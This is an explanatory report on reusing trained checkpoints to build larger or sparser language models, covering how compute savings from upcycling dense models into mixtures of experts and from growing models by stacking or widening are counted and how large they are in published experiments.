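# Reusing a trained checkpoint to start a larger or sparser model: can the compute savings be forecast?

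## What checkpoint reuse is and how its savings are counted

Checkpoint reuse means starting to train a neural network from the saved weights of an earlier network instead of from random numbers. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them from some point in training. Developers of language models tend to have several checkpoints available, since they often release a model in more than one size and can download others from public repositories such as Hugging Face. Two families of techniques reuse them. Upcycling copies a trained model into one that stores many more parameters but uses only some of them on any piece of text. Model growth copies a trained model into a larger one, such as one with more layers.

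The copied weights give the new model a head start, but in some experiments it then learns more slowly than a model that began from random weights, so it can lose that advantage. Developers would like to know in advance how much compute the copying will save. The answer depends heavily on how the compute is counted, and the same run can count as saving two thirds of the compute or as more than doubling it.

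### Parameters, compute and loss

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all of them are transformers, stacks of layers in which an attention block passes information between tokens and a feed-forward block then processes each token on its own. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, side by side in a layer. A small network called the router scores the experts and sends each token to a few of them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer with 128 experts, from which the router picks four. Each token uses about 3% of the experts in that layer but a larger share of the whole model, because attention and some other parts process every token. An MoE's total parameters are all those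 it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones.

The usual estimate of training cost is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions that the chips carry out. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *μpscaling Small Models*, break the six down into two operations per parameter on the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four on the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. For transformers they add a separate term for attention, whose cost grows with the length of text the model reads at once.

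FLOP counts are an imperfect guide to what training costs. An MoE must move tokens between chips and keep all its idle experts in memory, so it usually performs fewer useful operations per GPU-hour than a dense model. Tao and colleagues write the ratio of GPU-hours as the ratio of FLOP multiplied by the ratio of throughputs, and warn that poor throughput can wipe out a saving in FLOP. When the source model is dense and the new one is an MoE, a FLOP count probably overstates the source's share of the total cost.

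Most of this research measures quality by test loss, computed on text that the model did not see in training. For each token, the model gives some probability p to the token that really comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, so lower is better, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%, for the right token.

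Loss falls with size and data along fairly regular curves. For models trained from scratch, Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, use the form known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = A·D^−α + B·N^−β + E

Researchers fit the constants A, B, α, β and E to finished runs. The term with D shrinks as the model trains on more tokens, the term with N shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and E is the loss that remains however large D and N become. A reused model has two token counts, the source tokens (D1) used to train the source model and the continuation tokens (D2) used to train after the copying, so predicting its loss requires a longer formula that includes both.

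The same drop in loss takes a larger percentage increase in tokens as training goes on. Suppose that α is 0.3 and the token term is 0.5 nats. Lowering the term by 0.05 nats takes about 42% more tokens. Once the term has fallen to 0.25 nats, the same reduction takes 110% more. To convert a lead in loss into a saving, an experimenter therefore has to find out how many extra tokens a from-scratch run would need to close the gap.

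### Three baselines

Reuse only saves anything relative to some other way of getting an equally good model. The choice of alternative settles much of the result.

One way to measure the savings from upcycling is to compare it with continuing to train the dense model. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp et al., 2022), which introduced the upcycling of dense models into MoEs, reports this comparison for an image model. To improve accuracy on the ImageNet test by at least 1%, the dense model needed another 58% of its original training time, while the upcycled version needed 13%. The compute used to train the source model cancels out of this dense-continuation comparison because both options start from that model. The comparison suits someone who has a finished model and limited compute for improving it, but it doesn't show whether an MoE trained from random weights would have done better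 still.

Another test trains the target architecture from scratch for as many tokens as the reused model gets after copying. This equal-token baseline leaves out the source model's compute, which has already been spent and can't be recovered. Both runs therefore count as using the same compute, and the gap in loss between them is what the inherited weights contributed. The break-even point is the number of continuation tokens at which the gap closes. Beyond it, the developer would have done better with random weights, even without counting the source model's compute.

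A developer who has no checkpoint yet must run both training stages, so the proper comparison is a from-scratch run with the whole two-stage compute budget. Tao and colleagues explain that this equal-budget baseline is hard to beat because the dense stage uses compute that could have trained the target directly. Liew and colleagues report that without an existing source model, a compute-optimal dense model or MoE trained from scratch beats the two-stage route for a given budget.

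### Four measures and an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the sizes are realistic. A developer trains a dense model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then copies it into an MoE with eight experts per layer, two of them active for each token. If each feed-forward block holds three times as many parameters as an attention block, as in Liew and colleagues' models, running two experts instead of one block raises the active parameters to 1.75 billion and the total is 6.25 billion. Training the MoE for another 100 billion tokens takes 1.05 × 10²¹ FLOP. An identical MoE with random initial weights needs 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²¹ FLOP, to reach the same loss.

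The marginal saving excludes the compute used to train the source model. The continuation uses a third of the compute of the from-scratch run, so the marginal saving is 67%. The full-path saving includes the source model's training. Both stages together use 7.05 × 10²¹ FLOP, 2.2 times as much as the from-scratch run, so the full-path saving is −124%.

Two other measures compare the benefit with the size of the source run. The catch-up share is the number of tokens the from-scratch run needs to catch up, divided by the number of source tokens. Here it is 300 billion over 1 trillion, or 30%. The replacement ratio is the from-scratch compute avoided, divided by the compute used to train the source. Here it is 2.1 over 6, or 0.35, so each FLOP used on the source saved about a third of a FLOP later. The full path uses less compute than training from scratch only if this ratio is above 1. However,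 the ratios from several reuses add up, so if this checkpoint gave three new models the same benefit, the total would be 1.05 and the compute avoided would slightly exceed the compute used to train the source.

Reuse looks poor against the equal-budget baseline in this example. With 7.05 × 10²¹ FLOP, the from-scratch MoE could train on 671 billion tokens, more than twice what it needs. Some comparisons match total tokens instead of total compute, which would give it 1.1 trillion tokens. That baseline is even harder for reuse to beat, because each token takes 1.75 times as much compute in the MoE as in the dense source, so the from-scratch run would get 64% more compute than the two stages together.

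Savings in real experiments can be much larger. Ma and colleagues trained a small language model built like OpenAI's GPT-2 on 5 billion tokens, then doubled its width. The widened model took 6.5 million teraFLOP (a teraFLOP is 10¹² FLOP) to reach the final loss of a from-scratch run on 5 billion tokens, which took 37.9 million. Training the source model had taken 10.6 million, so the total was 17.2 million, and the from-scratch run used 2.2 times as much.

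Some researchers argue that it is fair to leave out the compute used to train the source model when it comes from a public repository, and point out that earlier growth papers, from Net2Net onwards, did the same. Counting all of that compute is fair only if the developer trained the source model for this one purpose and uses it once, and most cases fall between these two.

Finding good settings for the reused run also takes compute. Ma and colleagues used 19.7 million teraFLOP on a grid of 25 small trial runs. Adding the source, the trials and the continuation gives 36.8 million teraFLOP, only 3% below the from-scratch run. This comparison is harsh on reuse because it counts no tuning for the from-scratch run, and the trials would be a much smaller share of the total with a larger target model. Still, it shows how easily a large saving can disappear when compute omitted from the headline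 figure is counted.

Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, always count the compute used to train the source model. They built a 7-billion-parameter model by stacking four copies of a smaller one trained on 10 billion tokens. Because the smaller model had a quarter of the depth, training it took as much compute as training the full model on 2.5 billion tokens. The stacked model needed compute equivalent to 194 billion tokens to match a model trained from scratch on 300 billion.

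| Measure | Formula | Invented example | Ma and colleagues, GPT-2 | Du and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal saving | 1 − C2/Cs | 67% | 83% | 36% |
| Full-path saving | 1 − (C1 + C2)/Cs | −124% | 55% | 35% |
| Catch-up share | Ds/D1 | 30% | 100% | 3,000% |
| Replacement ratio | (Cs − C2)/C1 | 0.35 | 3.0 | 43 |

C1 is the compute spent on the source, and C2 is the compute spent on the continuation. Cs and Ds are the compute and tokens that a from-scratch run needs to reach the same loss. The percentages and ratios for the two real experiments follow from their published compute figures and token counts. Those for the 7B model assume that the 194 billion figure already accounts for training the source.

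The 7B model has the smallest marginal saving in the table and by far the highest replacement ratio, because its source took very little compute to train. Its catch-up share of 3,000% mostly reflects how briefly the source trained. Catch-up shares are comparable only between experiments whose source models had similar training, and even then the same share can correspond to different marginal savings. For example, Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a language MoE trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense model's original compute to catch up with the upcycled one. Liew and colleagues illustrate the figure with 2 trillion source tokens and 0.4 trillion continuation tokens, matched by 2.4 trillion from scratch, which would be a marginal saving of 83%. But Komatsuzaki and colleagues' graph plots both MoEs against extra training time, and its caption seems to mark where their curves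 meet. If so, the two runs were equally long and the marginal saving was zero.

### Faster and cheaper

Papers on model growth often report a speed-up, which is a larger number than the compute saving it represents. Du and colleagues report a 54.6% speed-up for their 7B result because 300 divided by 194 is 1.546, but the reduction in compute is 106 out of 300, or 35%. In general, a speed-up of s corresponds to a saving of s/(1 + s), so the saving is always below 100% even though the speed-up has no upper limit. *On the Transformer Growth for Progressive BERT Training* (2020) reports a speed-up of 107.1% for one method of growing BERT, an early Google language model, which corresponds to saving a little over half the FLOPs.

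The same method increased wall-clock training speed by only 73.6%, equivalent to a 42% saving in time. Either figure can describe how much faster the method is, but projections of training budgets should use the reduction in compute or GPU-hours and not mix it with the speedup.

### The choice of yardstick

All these measures assume that the two models being compared are equally good, which usually means they have equal loss. Measuring quality differently can change the saving or eliminate it. Ma and colleagues also widened an image-recognition network and trained it on CIFAR-100, a small dataset with 500 pictures per class. Judged by training loss, the reused network needed half the compute of the one trained from scratch. But on held-out pictures, the from-scratch network ended with lower loss and higher accuracy. Networks this large can fit such a small dataset almost perfectly, so their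 training loss is a poor guide to how well they handle new pictures. For the language model in the same paper, reuse gave better results on both training and validation loss.

Benchmark scores can also disagree with loss. Du and colleagues tried eight ways of growing a 400-million-parameter model to 1.1 billion parameters. By loss, five were slower than training from scratch, but four of those five finished with a higher average over seven accuracy tests. Widening the model by splitting its neurons, for example, was 0.7% slower by loss but averaged 51.3%, against 50.1% for the from-scratch model. Forecasts are better fitted to loss, because gaps of about a point or less may be partly luck and a single average gives no clear way to convert them into tokens. A developer who cares about the finished model still has to check that the advantage carries over. Komatsuzaki and colleagues checked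 this by fine-tuning their models, which means training them further on particular tasks. The image models' gains carried over fairly cleanly. Upcycled language models also tended to do better, but with more scatter in the results.

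## Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Komatsuzaki and colleagues' original upcycling recipe keeps the number and shape of the source model's layers. The only large change is that some feed-forward blocks become sets of copies. Later recipes follow the same steps but differ in how they combine the copies' outputs, which determines whether the new model initially performs as well as its source.

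### The copying procedure

The developer first copies the parts that every token will still use: the attention blocks, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output layer, and the normalisation layers (which keep the numbers passing between blocks in a steady range). The developer then copies the feed-forward block once per expert, so all the experts in a layer start out identical.

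Liew and colleagues convert every layer. Leaving out the embeddings and output layer, they give these approximate parameter counts for a model with n layers of width d:

Dense: (4 + 12) × n × d² = 16nd²

Active, with two experts per token: (4 + 12 × 2) × n × d² = 28nd²

Total, with eight experts: (4 + 12 × 8) × n × d² = 100nd²

The 4 stands for attention and the 12 for one feed-forward block. Dividing by the dense count gives the ratios in the earlier invented example, 1.75 for active parameters and 6.25 for the total. During training, the chips must also hold a gradient and optimiser data for each stored parameter, so memory needs grow far more than compute per token. Komatsuzaki and colleagues converted only half the layers, with 32 experts in each, because converting more made the model slower and reduced its initial quality further. In a model with Liew and colleagues' proportions, converting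 half the layers to eight experts each would cut the two ratios to about 1.4 and 3.6.

The router is the one part with no counterpart in the source model, and developers usually give it random weights. It is typically a single matrix that computes a score for each expert from the token's vector. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In top-k routing, the token goes to the k experts with the highest probabilities. Komatsuzaki and colleagues mostly used Expert Choice routing instead, in which each expert takes the tokens with the highest probabilities for it. This gives every expert the same amount of work, but one token may go to several experts while another goes to none. Expert Choice also compares tokens with later ones, which a model that writes one token at a time can't do, so they used top-2 routing in the part of their language models that generates text.

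A randomly initialized router may waste some of what the source model has learned. In *Router Upcycling*, Ran, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead built routers from the attention block just before the experts. Attention compares two kinds of vector computed from tokens, called queries and keys. They reused the query matrices to turn each token into eight queries, and gave each expert a fixed starting key by averaging keys over about 42 million tokens. An expert's score is the sum of its key's matches with the eight queries. They upcycled a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters into a mixture of eight experts and trained it on 100 billion tokens. It averaged 45.8 on ten benchmarks, against 43.8 with an ordinary randomly initialized router. A two-layer router with about as many parameters as theirs scored 42.0, so the gain probably doesn't come from the router's extra size.

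The developer also has to decide whether to keep the optimiser state. Optimisers such as Adam set the size of each update using running averages of each weight's recent gradients, and these averages can be copied along with the weights. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that keeping the state helped their image models but made no difference to their language models, so they kept it only for the image models.

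Training then continues with a load-balancing loss added to the usual one. Without it, a router can fall into the habit of ignoring some experts, which then receive no training and so never become worth choosing. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, write the penalty for each layer as

penalty = c × N × Σ uᵢpᵢ

where N is the number of experts, uᵢ is expert i's average share of the routing weight, pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and c is a small constant. If all the experts get equal use, the penalty is c. If one expert gets everything, it is N times as large. Liew and colleagues set c to 0.001, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues set it to 0.01. A newer alternative needs no penalty: the training software adds a bias to each expert's score and adjusts it according to how busy that expert has been.

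The experts don't stay identical for long, because the router sends them different tokens and they receive different gradients. Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried to make them diverge faster by adding random noise to the copies. Small amounts of noise had little or no effect, and large amounts made the model worse.

### When the copy preserves the source model's outputs

Upcycling preserves the model's function only if the weights on the chosen experts sum to 1. Liew and colleagues describe it without this condition, as function-preserving whatever the router does, because every expert gives the same output.

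Suppose each of eight experts is a copy of the dense block, whose output for some token is y, and the router's two highest probabilities are 0.16 and 0.14. Selecting the top two experts first and applying softmax only to their scores gives weights of 0.53 and 0.47. The layer's output is then 0.53y + 0.47y = y, the same as the dense block's. Applying softmax to all eight scores and keeping the top two probabilities as weights gives 0.16y + 0.14y = 0.30y, a 70% loss of output before training starts. With a random router, all the probabilities are usually close to 1/8, so the output shrinks to about a quarter of y.

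In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA compared the two orders and consistently got better results by applying softmax first and correcting the shrinkage separately. They suggest that selecting first discards information about the absolute size of the scores. However, selecting first does preserve the source model's outputs, and Mistral used it in its Mixtral models.

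Another disadvantage is that the router gets no gradient from the prediction loss at the start of training. While the experts are identical and their weights sum to 1, the layer outputs y whichever experts the router picks. With only one active expert, the router never gets a gradient from this loss, because softmax over a single score always equals 1.

Shrinkage may also explain some results about the number of experts. Komatsuzaki and colleagues saw a larger initial drop in quality with very many experts, as expected if the average probability falls as the number of experts rises. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 helped their image models but hurt their language models. Ran and colleagues found that going from eight experts to 16 lowered the average score from 43.8 to 40.8 with ordinary routers and from 45.8 to 42.5 with their own. They attribute the drop to the limited size of the attention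 heads from which they built their routers, but the ordinary routers don't use attention heads and lost almost as much. Their formula applies softmax first, so unless they corrected for it, doubling the number of experts would have cut the initial output from about a quarter of y to an eighth.

### Narrower experts

Many recent MoEs use fine-grained experts, which are narrower than an ordinary feed-forward block, and activate more of them for each token. A developer can't make these experts by copying the whole dense block. He et al. introduced a way to split the block that preserves the source model's function.

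A basic feed-forward block has two matrices. The first expands the token's vector, often to four times its width. An activation function then transforms each of the resulting values, and the second matrix shrinks the vector back to its original width. Each intermediate value contributes separately to the output, so if a developer divides these values into eight shards, the shard outputs add up to the output of the whole block. Making eight copies of each shard gives 64 experts, and running eight of them takes about as much compute as the dense block did.

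The eight experts have to be eight different shards, but a router that picked eight of the 64 at random would get one copy of each only about once in 264 tries. Usually it would pick some shards more than once and miss others, and the combined output would be wrong. When He and colleagues tried the obvious approach, the loss started very high and never came back down to the source model's level.

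Their solution, virtual-group initialisation, puts the eight copies of each shard in their own group. The developer draws random router weights for one group and copies them to the other seven. If the third copy scores highest in one group, it scores highest in all of them, so the top eight experts are the third copies of the eight shards, which together make one complete block. The grouping sets only the initial router weights. Training can change each expert's weights separately, so the top eight may not include one of every shard later on.

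The output is still too small. Each shard should have a weight of 1, but it gets only about 1/64 if the router applies softmax before choosing experts. With E copies of each of G shards and T active experts, He and colleagues calculate that the layer's initial output is T/(E × G²) of the dense block's. Here that is 8/(8 × 64), or 1/64. They correct this by scaling up each expert's two weight matrices. Their 15-billion-parameter model uses an activation function called squared ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and squares positive ones. Multiplying both matrices by s makes the function's inputs s times as large, its outputs s² times as large and the expert's final output s³ times as large. To make the final output 64 times as large, s must be the cube root of 64, which is 4.

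| Upcycled model | Softmax applied | First output, as a share of the dense block's | Factor for both matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 full-width experts, 2 active | After selection | 1 | 1 |
| 8 full-width experts, 2 active | Before selection | 1/4 | 1.6 |
| 8 full-width experts, 1 active | Before selection | 1/8 | 2 |
| 64 narrow experts, 8 active | After selection | 1/8 | 2 |
| 64 narrow experts, 8 active | Before selection | 1/64 | 4 |

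The shares apply when the router's initial probabilities are nearly equal and the narrow experts use virtual groups. The factors hold for squared ReLU, though He and colleagues found the same rule worked just as well in a 2-billion-parameter model with a different activation function. They tried factors of 2, 2.5 and 4 on that model with 64 experts, and 4 worked best.

Rescaling the weights also lowered training loss by 1.5% in the 15-billion-parameter model with eight full-width experts, one of them active. Enlarging only the second matrix was less effective than enlarging both, and multiplying the layer's output by a constant worked poorly. Both alternatives could restore the same initial output, so the differences must come from how the weights train afterwards. Preserving the source model's function is evidently not enough to make an upcycled model learn well.

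NVIDIA has since added the method to its standard training software. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists virtual groups, expert weight scaling and softmax before selection as the software's upcycling approach.

### Settings for the continued training

He et al. tested most of their other choices on two dense models: Nemotron 2B, already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and Nemotron-4 15B, already trained on 8 trillion. Each test run used about 0.1 trillion additional tokens. At that length, upcycling the 2B model gave a loss 1.1% lower than training the dense version further.

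The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, strongly affected the results. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training, and the 2B model had finished at a tenth of its peak rate. Continuing at this low rate gave better results at first, but they soon stopped improving. Raising the rate back to its peak, or to half of it, and then lowering it again gave better results by the end. The low rate left the experts almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original block close to 1, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction. With the higher rate, the similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. He et al. suggest that larger updates helped the model move away from the dense model's solution and let the experts diversify.

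They also compared batches (the text used for one update) of 2, 4 and 32 million tokens. The model learned faster with 4 million tokens than with 2 million, and did worst with 32 million. They expected MoEs to need bigger batches than dense models because each expert processes only part of the batch, which is a quarter if two of eight experts are active for each token and the load is even. They found that the load-balancing penalty worked best with a constant between 0.001 and 0.01. Without the penalty, some experts went unused and learning plateaued early.

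With compute per token held constant, 64 narrow experts did better than eight full-width ones in both models, but 128 and 256 brought little further benefit, and in the 15B model 256 did slightly worse than 64. The advantage of 64 seems limited to short runs, because narrow and full-width experts ended with similar losses after a trillion tokens or more. Activating two full-width experts per token instead of one lowered the 15B model's training loss from 1.380 to 1.358 but used more compute. Neither adding an expert that processes every token nor re-randomising part of each expert's weights improved the 2B model.

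Narrow experts are also less efficient to run than their FLOP count suggests. They split the work into many small matrix multiplications, which use GPUs poorly. NVIDIA also reports that sorting and routing tokens adds about 9% to the time an MoE layer takes, even after optimisation. For this reason, He et al. kept developing recipes for both types of expert.

### The Nemotron-4 experiment

He et al. then trained two upcycled versions of Nemotron-4 15B on 1 trillion tokens each, an eighth of the number used to train the source model. As a baseline, they trained the dense model further on the same trillion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects.

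| Model | Compute per token | Validation loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Dense level | 1.623 | 59.3 |
| Dense model, 1 trillion more tokens | Dense level | 1.377 | 65.3 |
| 64 narrow experts, 8 active | About the dense level | 1.320 | 66.2 |
| 8 full-width experts, 2 active | Higher | 1.306 | 67.6 |

The paper's headline comparison is between scores of 67.6 and 65.3, but the higher-scoring model used more compute per token. At roughly equal compute, the gain was 0.9 points. Loss is firmer evidence. The narrow-expert model's loss was 4.1% lower than the dense model's, and the full-width model's was 5.2% lower. The two upcycled models also differed in batch size and expert width, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the additional compute.

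Most of the improvement over the source model came from the additional training, which raised the dense model's MMLU score by six points. The MoE architecture added another 0.9 to 2.3 points. He et al. report that the gap between the MoE and dense models grew as training went on, so a shorter run would probably have shown a smaller benefit.

The baseline is continued training of the dense model, so the results show that upcycling was the better way to use a trillion more tokens on an existing 15B model, but not how much compute the inherited weights saved.

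### Experts from separately trained models

Experts copied from the same block start out identical. Sukhbaatar and colleagues, at Meta, instead trained the experts on different data before combining them. They made three copies of Llama-2 7B, an open dense model, and trained one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The feed-forward blocks of these three models and of the original became the four experts in each layer. They averaged the four models' attention weights and other parameters, added a randomly initialised router, and trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens with two experts active. The merge isn't function-preserving, because the combined model mixes four different models and initially behaves like none of them.

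Branch-Train-MiX needs much more compute than copying. By the 6 × N × D estimate, training the three specialists took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP and the final stage took about 0.5 × 10²². The total is nearly 30% of the compute needed to train a model of this size on Llama-2's 2 trillion tokens. Unless the specialists already existed for some other purpose, the compute used to train them is part of the compute needed for the new model.

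Sukhbaatar and colleagues did count this compute when they compared the method with ordinary upcycling. Branch-Train-MiX used 926 GPU-days and averaged 47.9 over a broad set of benchmarks. Ordinary upcycling, with four identical experts, used 1,007 GPU-days and averaged 47.3. The scores are close, but Branch-Train-MiX trained on 533 billion tokens and ordinary upcycling on only 252 billion. By the same estimate, Branch-Train-MiX performed about 40% more FLOP in 8% less GPU time, because dense models are easier to train efficiently and separate models don't need to exchange data. Part of that advantage may come from the experiment's simple MoE software, since better software would speed up ordinary upcycling more than Branch-Train-MiX. When both methods used the same data, ordinary upcycling averaged 46.3, and the dense model, trained further, averaged 44.5.

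Splitting the specialised blocks did not improve the model. After 10 billion tokens of combined training, the standard version, which kept the blocks whole, averaged 34.7 on five tests. Mixing pieces of all four blocks into every expert lowered the average to 22.2. Halving each block gave 28.0 with two of the eight halves active and 34.5 with four. Freezing the experts during combined training did not change the average, so this stage seems mostly to train the router and repair the averaged attention weights.

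Zhang, Gritsch and colleagues (2024), in *BAM! Just Like That*, argue that averaging the specialists' attention blocks discards what those blocks have learned. Their method, BAM, turns the attention blocks into experts too. It runs all the attention experts for every token and weights their outputs, because choosing only one or two gave no improvement over Branch-Train-MiX on most kinds of text. They tested BAM on dense models with 590 million and 2 billion parameters, training specialists in code, law and mathematics on 100 billion tokens each. Those 300 billion tokens were 75% of what the smaller source model had trained on and 40% of what the larger one had, so the extra compute was proportionally greater than in Meta's experiments.

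With the same compute for the combined stage, the larger BAM model averaged 33.5% on benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for Branch-Train-MiX. BAM also had lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) than Branch-Train-MiX on all four kinds of text, but its gains over the source model were modest. On mathematical text, perplexity fell from the source model's 3.71 to 3.57, while the mathematics specialist alone reached 3.20. On general text, BAM was worse than the source model, at 10.19 against 9.83.

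BAM also takes more computation to run. In the smaller model, the version with these gains used 2.2 times as many FLOP per token as Branch-Train-MiX when generating text and took 28% longer to produce a short answer. Some of its advantage comes from that extra computation, but probably not all. When Zhang and colleagues gave Branch-Train-MiX enough experts to match BAM in active and total parameters, with nearly the same FLOP per token, BAM still had slightly lower perplexity on every kind of text.

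## Growing a model in depth, width or number of experts

Model growth, unlike upcycling, enlarges a model without changing its type. It can add layers, widen the existing layers or, if the model is already an MoE, add experts.

Growth can save compute because training takes less compute per token before the expansion, and because the expanded model may then learn faster than one with random weights. Suppose a run spends a share f of its tokens at the smaller size, where each token takes a fraction r of the compute it takes at full size. If the final model is as good as one trained from scratch on the same number of tokens, training at the smaller size has saved f × (1 − r) of the from-scratch run's compute, and any larger saving has to come from faster learning.

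Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) established the idea in deep learning with *Net2Net*. They pointed out that engineers train many networks in succession while experimenting with designs, and that starting each one from scratch is wasteful. Their method made a network wider or deeper without changing the function it computed. In 2019, Gong and colleagues grew BERT by progressive stacking. They trained a shallow model, doubled its depth by placing a copy of all its layers on top, trained it further and repeated the process. According to *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023), Gong's group thought this worked because lower and upper layers have similar attention patterns, so a copied layer is already roughly suited to its new position.

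### Stacking layers

Stacking a six-layer model four times gives a 24-layer model in which layers 7, 13 and 19 start with the weights of layer 1. The embeddings and output layer appear only once. Stacking changes the model's outputs. Layer 1 learned to process embeddings, but its copy at position 7 receives vectors that six layers have already transformed, so the loss jumps right after the copying.

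Setting the last matrix of a new block to all zeros avoids the jump. Each block in a transformer adds its output to the vector passing through, so the new block has no effect until training changes that matrix.

Du and colleagues used eight methods, including stacking and zeroed layers, to grow their 400-million-parameter model. They trained the source on 10 billion tokens and the grown model on another 97.5 billion, which together took as much compute as training the larger model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the speed-up over that from-scratch run, judged by training loss.

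| Source of the new parameters | Added as layers | Added as width |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of trained parameters | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned combinations of trained parameters | 48.6% | −15.4% |
| Some new matrices set to zero | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random values, phased in with a mask | −25.7% | −13.8% |

Plain stacking did best, followed closely by zeroed layers, which preserve the outputs. Preserving the outputs therefore seems to matter little when adding depth. Random layers may have done poorly partly because Du and colleagues added them all at once, whereas the original version of that method adds them in many small steps.

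The order of the copied layers matters more. Du and colleagues tripled an eight-layer model either by repeating the whole stack or by repeating each layer in place. Repeating the whole stack keeps 21 of the 23 links between neighbouring layers as they were in the source, while repeating each layer keeps only seven. Both versions did equally well at first, but the one with each layer repeated in place fell behind as training continued. Repeating only the first three layers of a six-layer model gave worse results than training from scratch. Growing in one step also beat Gong's gradual doubling by 2.4 points of average accuracy after 100 billion tokens.

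The paper recommends a growth factor of four, though its tests only place the best value between two and four. A 32-layer model grown from two layers still beat the from-scratch baseline, but one grown from a single layer didn't. Other tests varied the number of tokens used to train the source model from zero to 50 billion. Stacking untrained layers was no better than random initialisation, so the benefit depends on what the source has learned. Even 1 billion tokens gave a clear speed-up.

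The 7-billion-parameter model, which had the 54.6% speed-up and 35% saving, used the same growth factor. Its replacement ratio is 43 if the reported 194 billion tokens include those used to train the source model, and 42 if they don't.

Most of this saving comes from the stacked model's lower loss. The early steps train on 10 billion tokens at a quarter of the full compute, which saves the equivalent of only 7.5 billion of the roughly 106 billion tokens saved in total. Late in training, even a small reduction in loss takes a great many tokens, so a small change in either model's final loss would change the ratio considerably.

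Du and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on 750 billion tokens, nearly 100 times the compute-optimal number, to see whether stacking's lead would last. The speed-up was 53.1% at 400 billion tokens and 31.0% at 700 billion. As a share of compute, the saving fell from 35% to 24%, but in tokens it rose from about 139 billion to 166 billion. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the gap in loss and predicted that stacking would still give a lower loss after 8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as they tested.

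*UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts training with a shallow model and uses the compute this saves later in the same run. The model starts with a quarter of the baseline's layers, grows to half after 9.7% of the tokens and reaches full depth after 23%. At each expansion, the Adam optimiser's running averages are copied along with the weights. After 44.3% of the tokens, the model starts to loop, running a block of middle layers more than once per token. If compute is proportional to depth, the shallow stages save about 14% of the baseline's compute, enough to run the remaining 56% of the tokens at 25% greater depth.

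The baseline is a dense model trained from scratch with the same number of parameters, tokens and training FLOP, counting the compute from every stage. At 1.3 billion parameters, UpLoop lowered the loss from 2.43 to 2.40 and raised the average score on 22 tasks from 22.99 to 27.52. More than half of that rise came from two tasks that involve tracking the values of variables. The finished model also needs more compute to run than the baseline because it still loops during inference.

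Those results measure quality at equal compute, but a smaller experiment, with 370 million parameters, gives a better idea of the compute saved by growing a model. A model with the same looped architecture, trained from scratch on the same tokens, used 1.20 times as much compute as UpLoop and still ended with a higher loss (2.76 against 2.74). Growing the model therefore saved at least 17% of the compute.

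### Widening layers

Net2Net widens a layer by duplicating some of its neurons. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 and the next layer multiplies this by 0.6, for a contribution of 1.2. A developer can copy the neuron with its incoming weights and split the outgoing weight of 0.6 into two weights of 0.3. Each of the two neurons then contributes 0.6, so the total is still 1.2.

However, the two copies receive identical gradients at every step, so they stay identical and the wider layer can't represent anything the narrow one couldn't. An uneven split, such as 0.4 and 0.2, makes the gradients for the copies' incoming weights differ in size, but Adam reduces the effect because it divides each update by the typical size of that weight's gradients. Du and colleagues used uneven splits and still found no speed-up from widening. When they mixed 20% random noise into the copied weights, the widened model's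 average accuracy was 0.41 points higher after 40 billion tokens.

Modern normalisation layers complicate widening further. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square (RMS), the typical size of its entries. If the developer copies only some of the entries, the RMS changes, and so does everything the model computes afterwards. Du and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that, for this reason, their splitting method can't preserve the outputs exactly.

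Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, studied widening in the middle of a run. Earlier work mostly widened models within the first 10% to 30% of training, which limits the compute saved. If the smaller model uses half as much compute per token, for example, expanding it after 10% of the tokens saves only 5% of the compute unless the expanded model also learns faster. Yu, Ma and colleagues trained an MoE with 0.5 billion active and 2.5 billion total parameters on 200 billion tokens. Halfway through, they doubled either the inner width of the experts or the length of the vectors that pass between layers.

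Their method keeps the RMS of those vectors steady when the width changes. Each value that a layer outputs is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the developer doubles the number of inputs by copying both the inputs and their weights, every term appears twice and the sum doubles, so the weights must be halved. If the new weights are random, the new terms are unrelated to the old ones and the sum typically grows only by a factor of √2, so the weights must be multiplied by about 0.71.

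This rescaling increased the initial jump in loss but lowered the final loss in all five combinations of copied, random and zero weights that Yu and colleagues tried on the experts. Among the rescaled versions, copying both sides did noticeably worse than the others, which they attribute to the identical gradients. Their solution keeps the copied weights but, for the new parameters only, resets Adam's running averages and raises the learning rate again.

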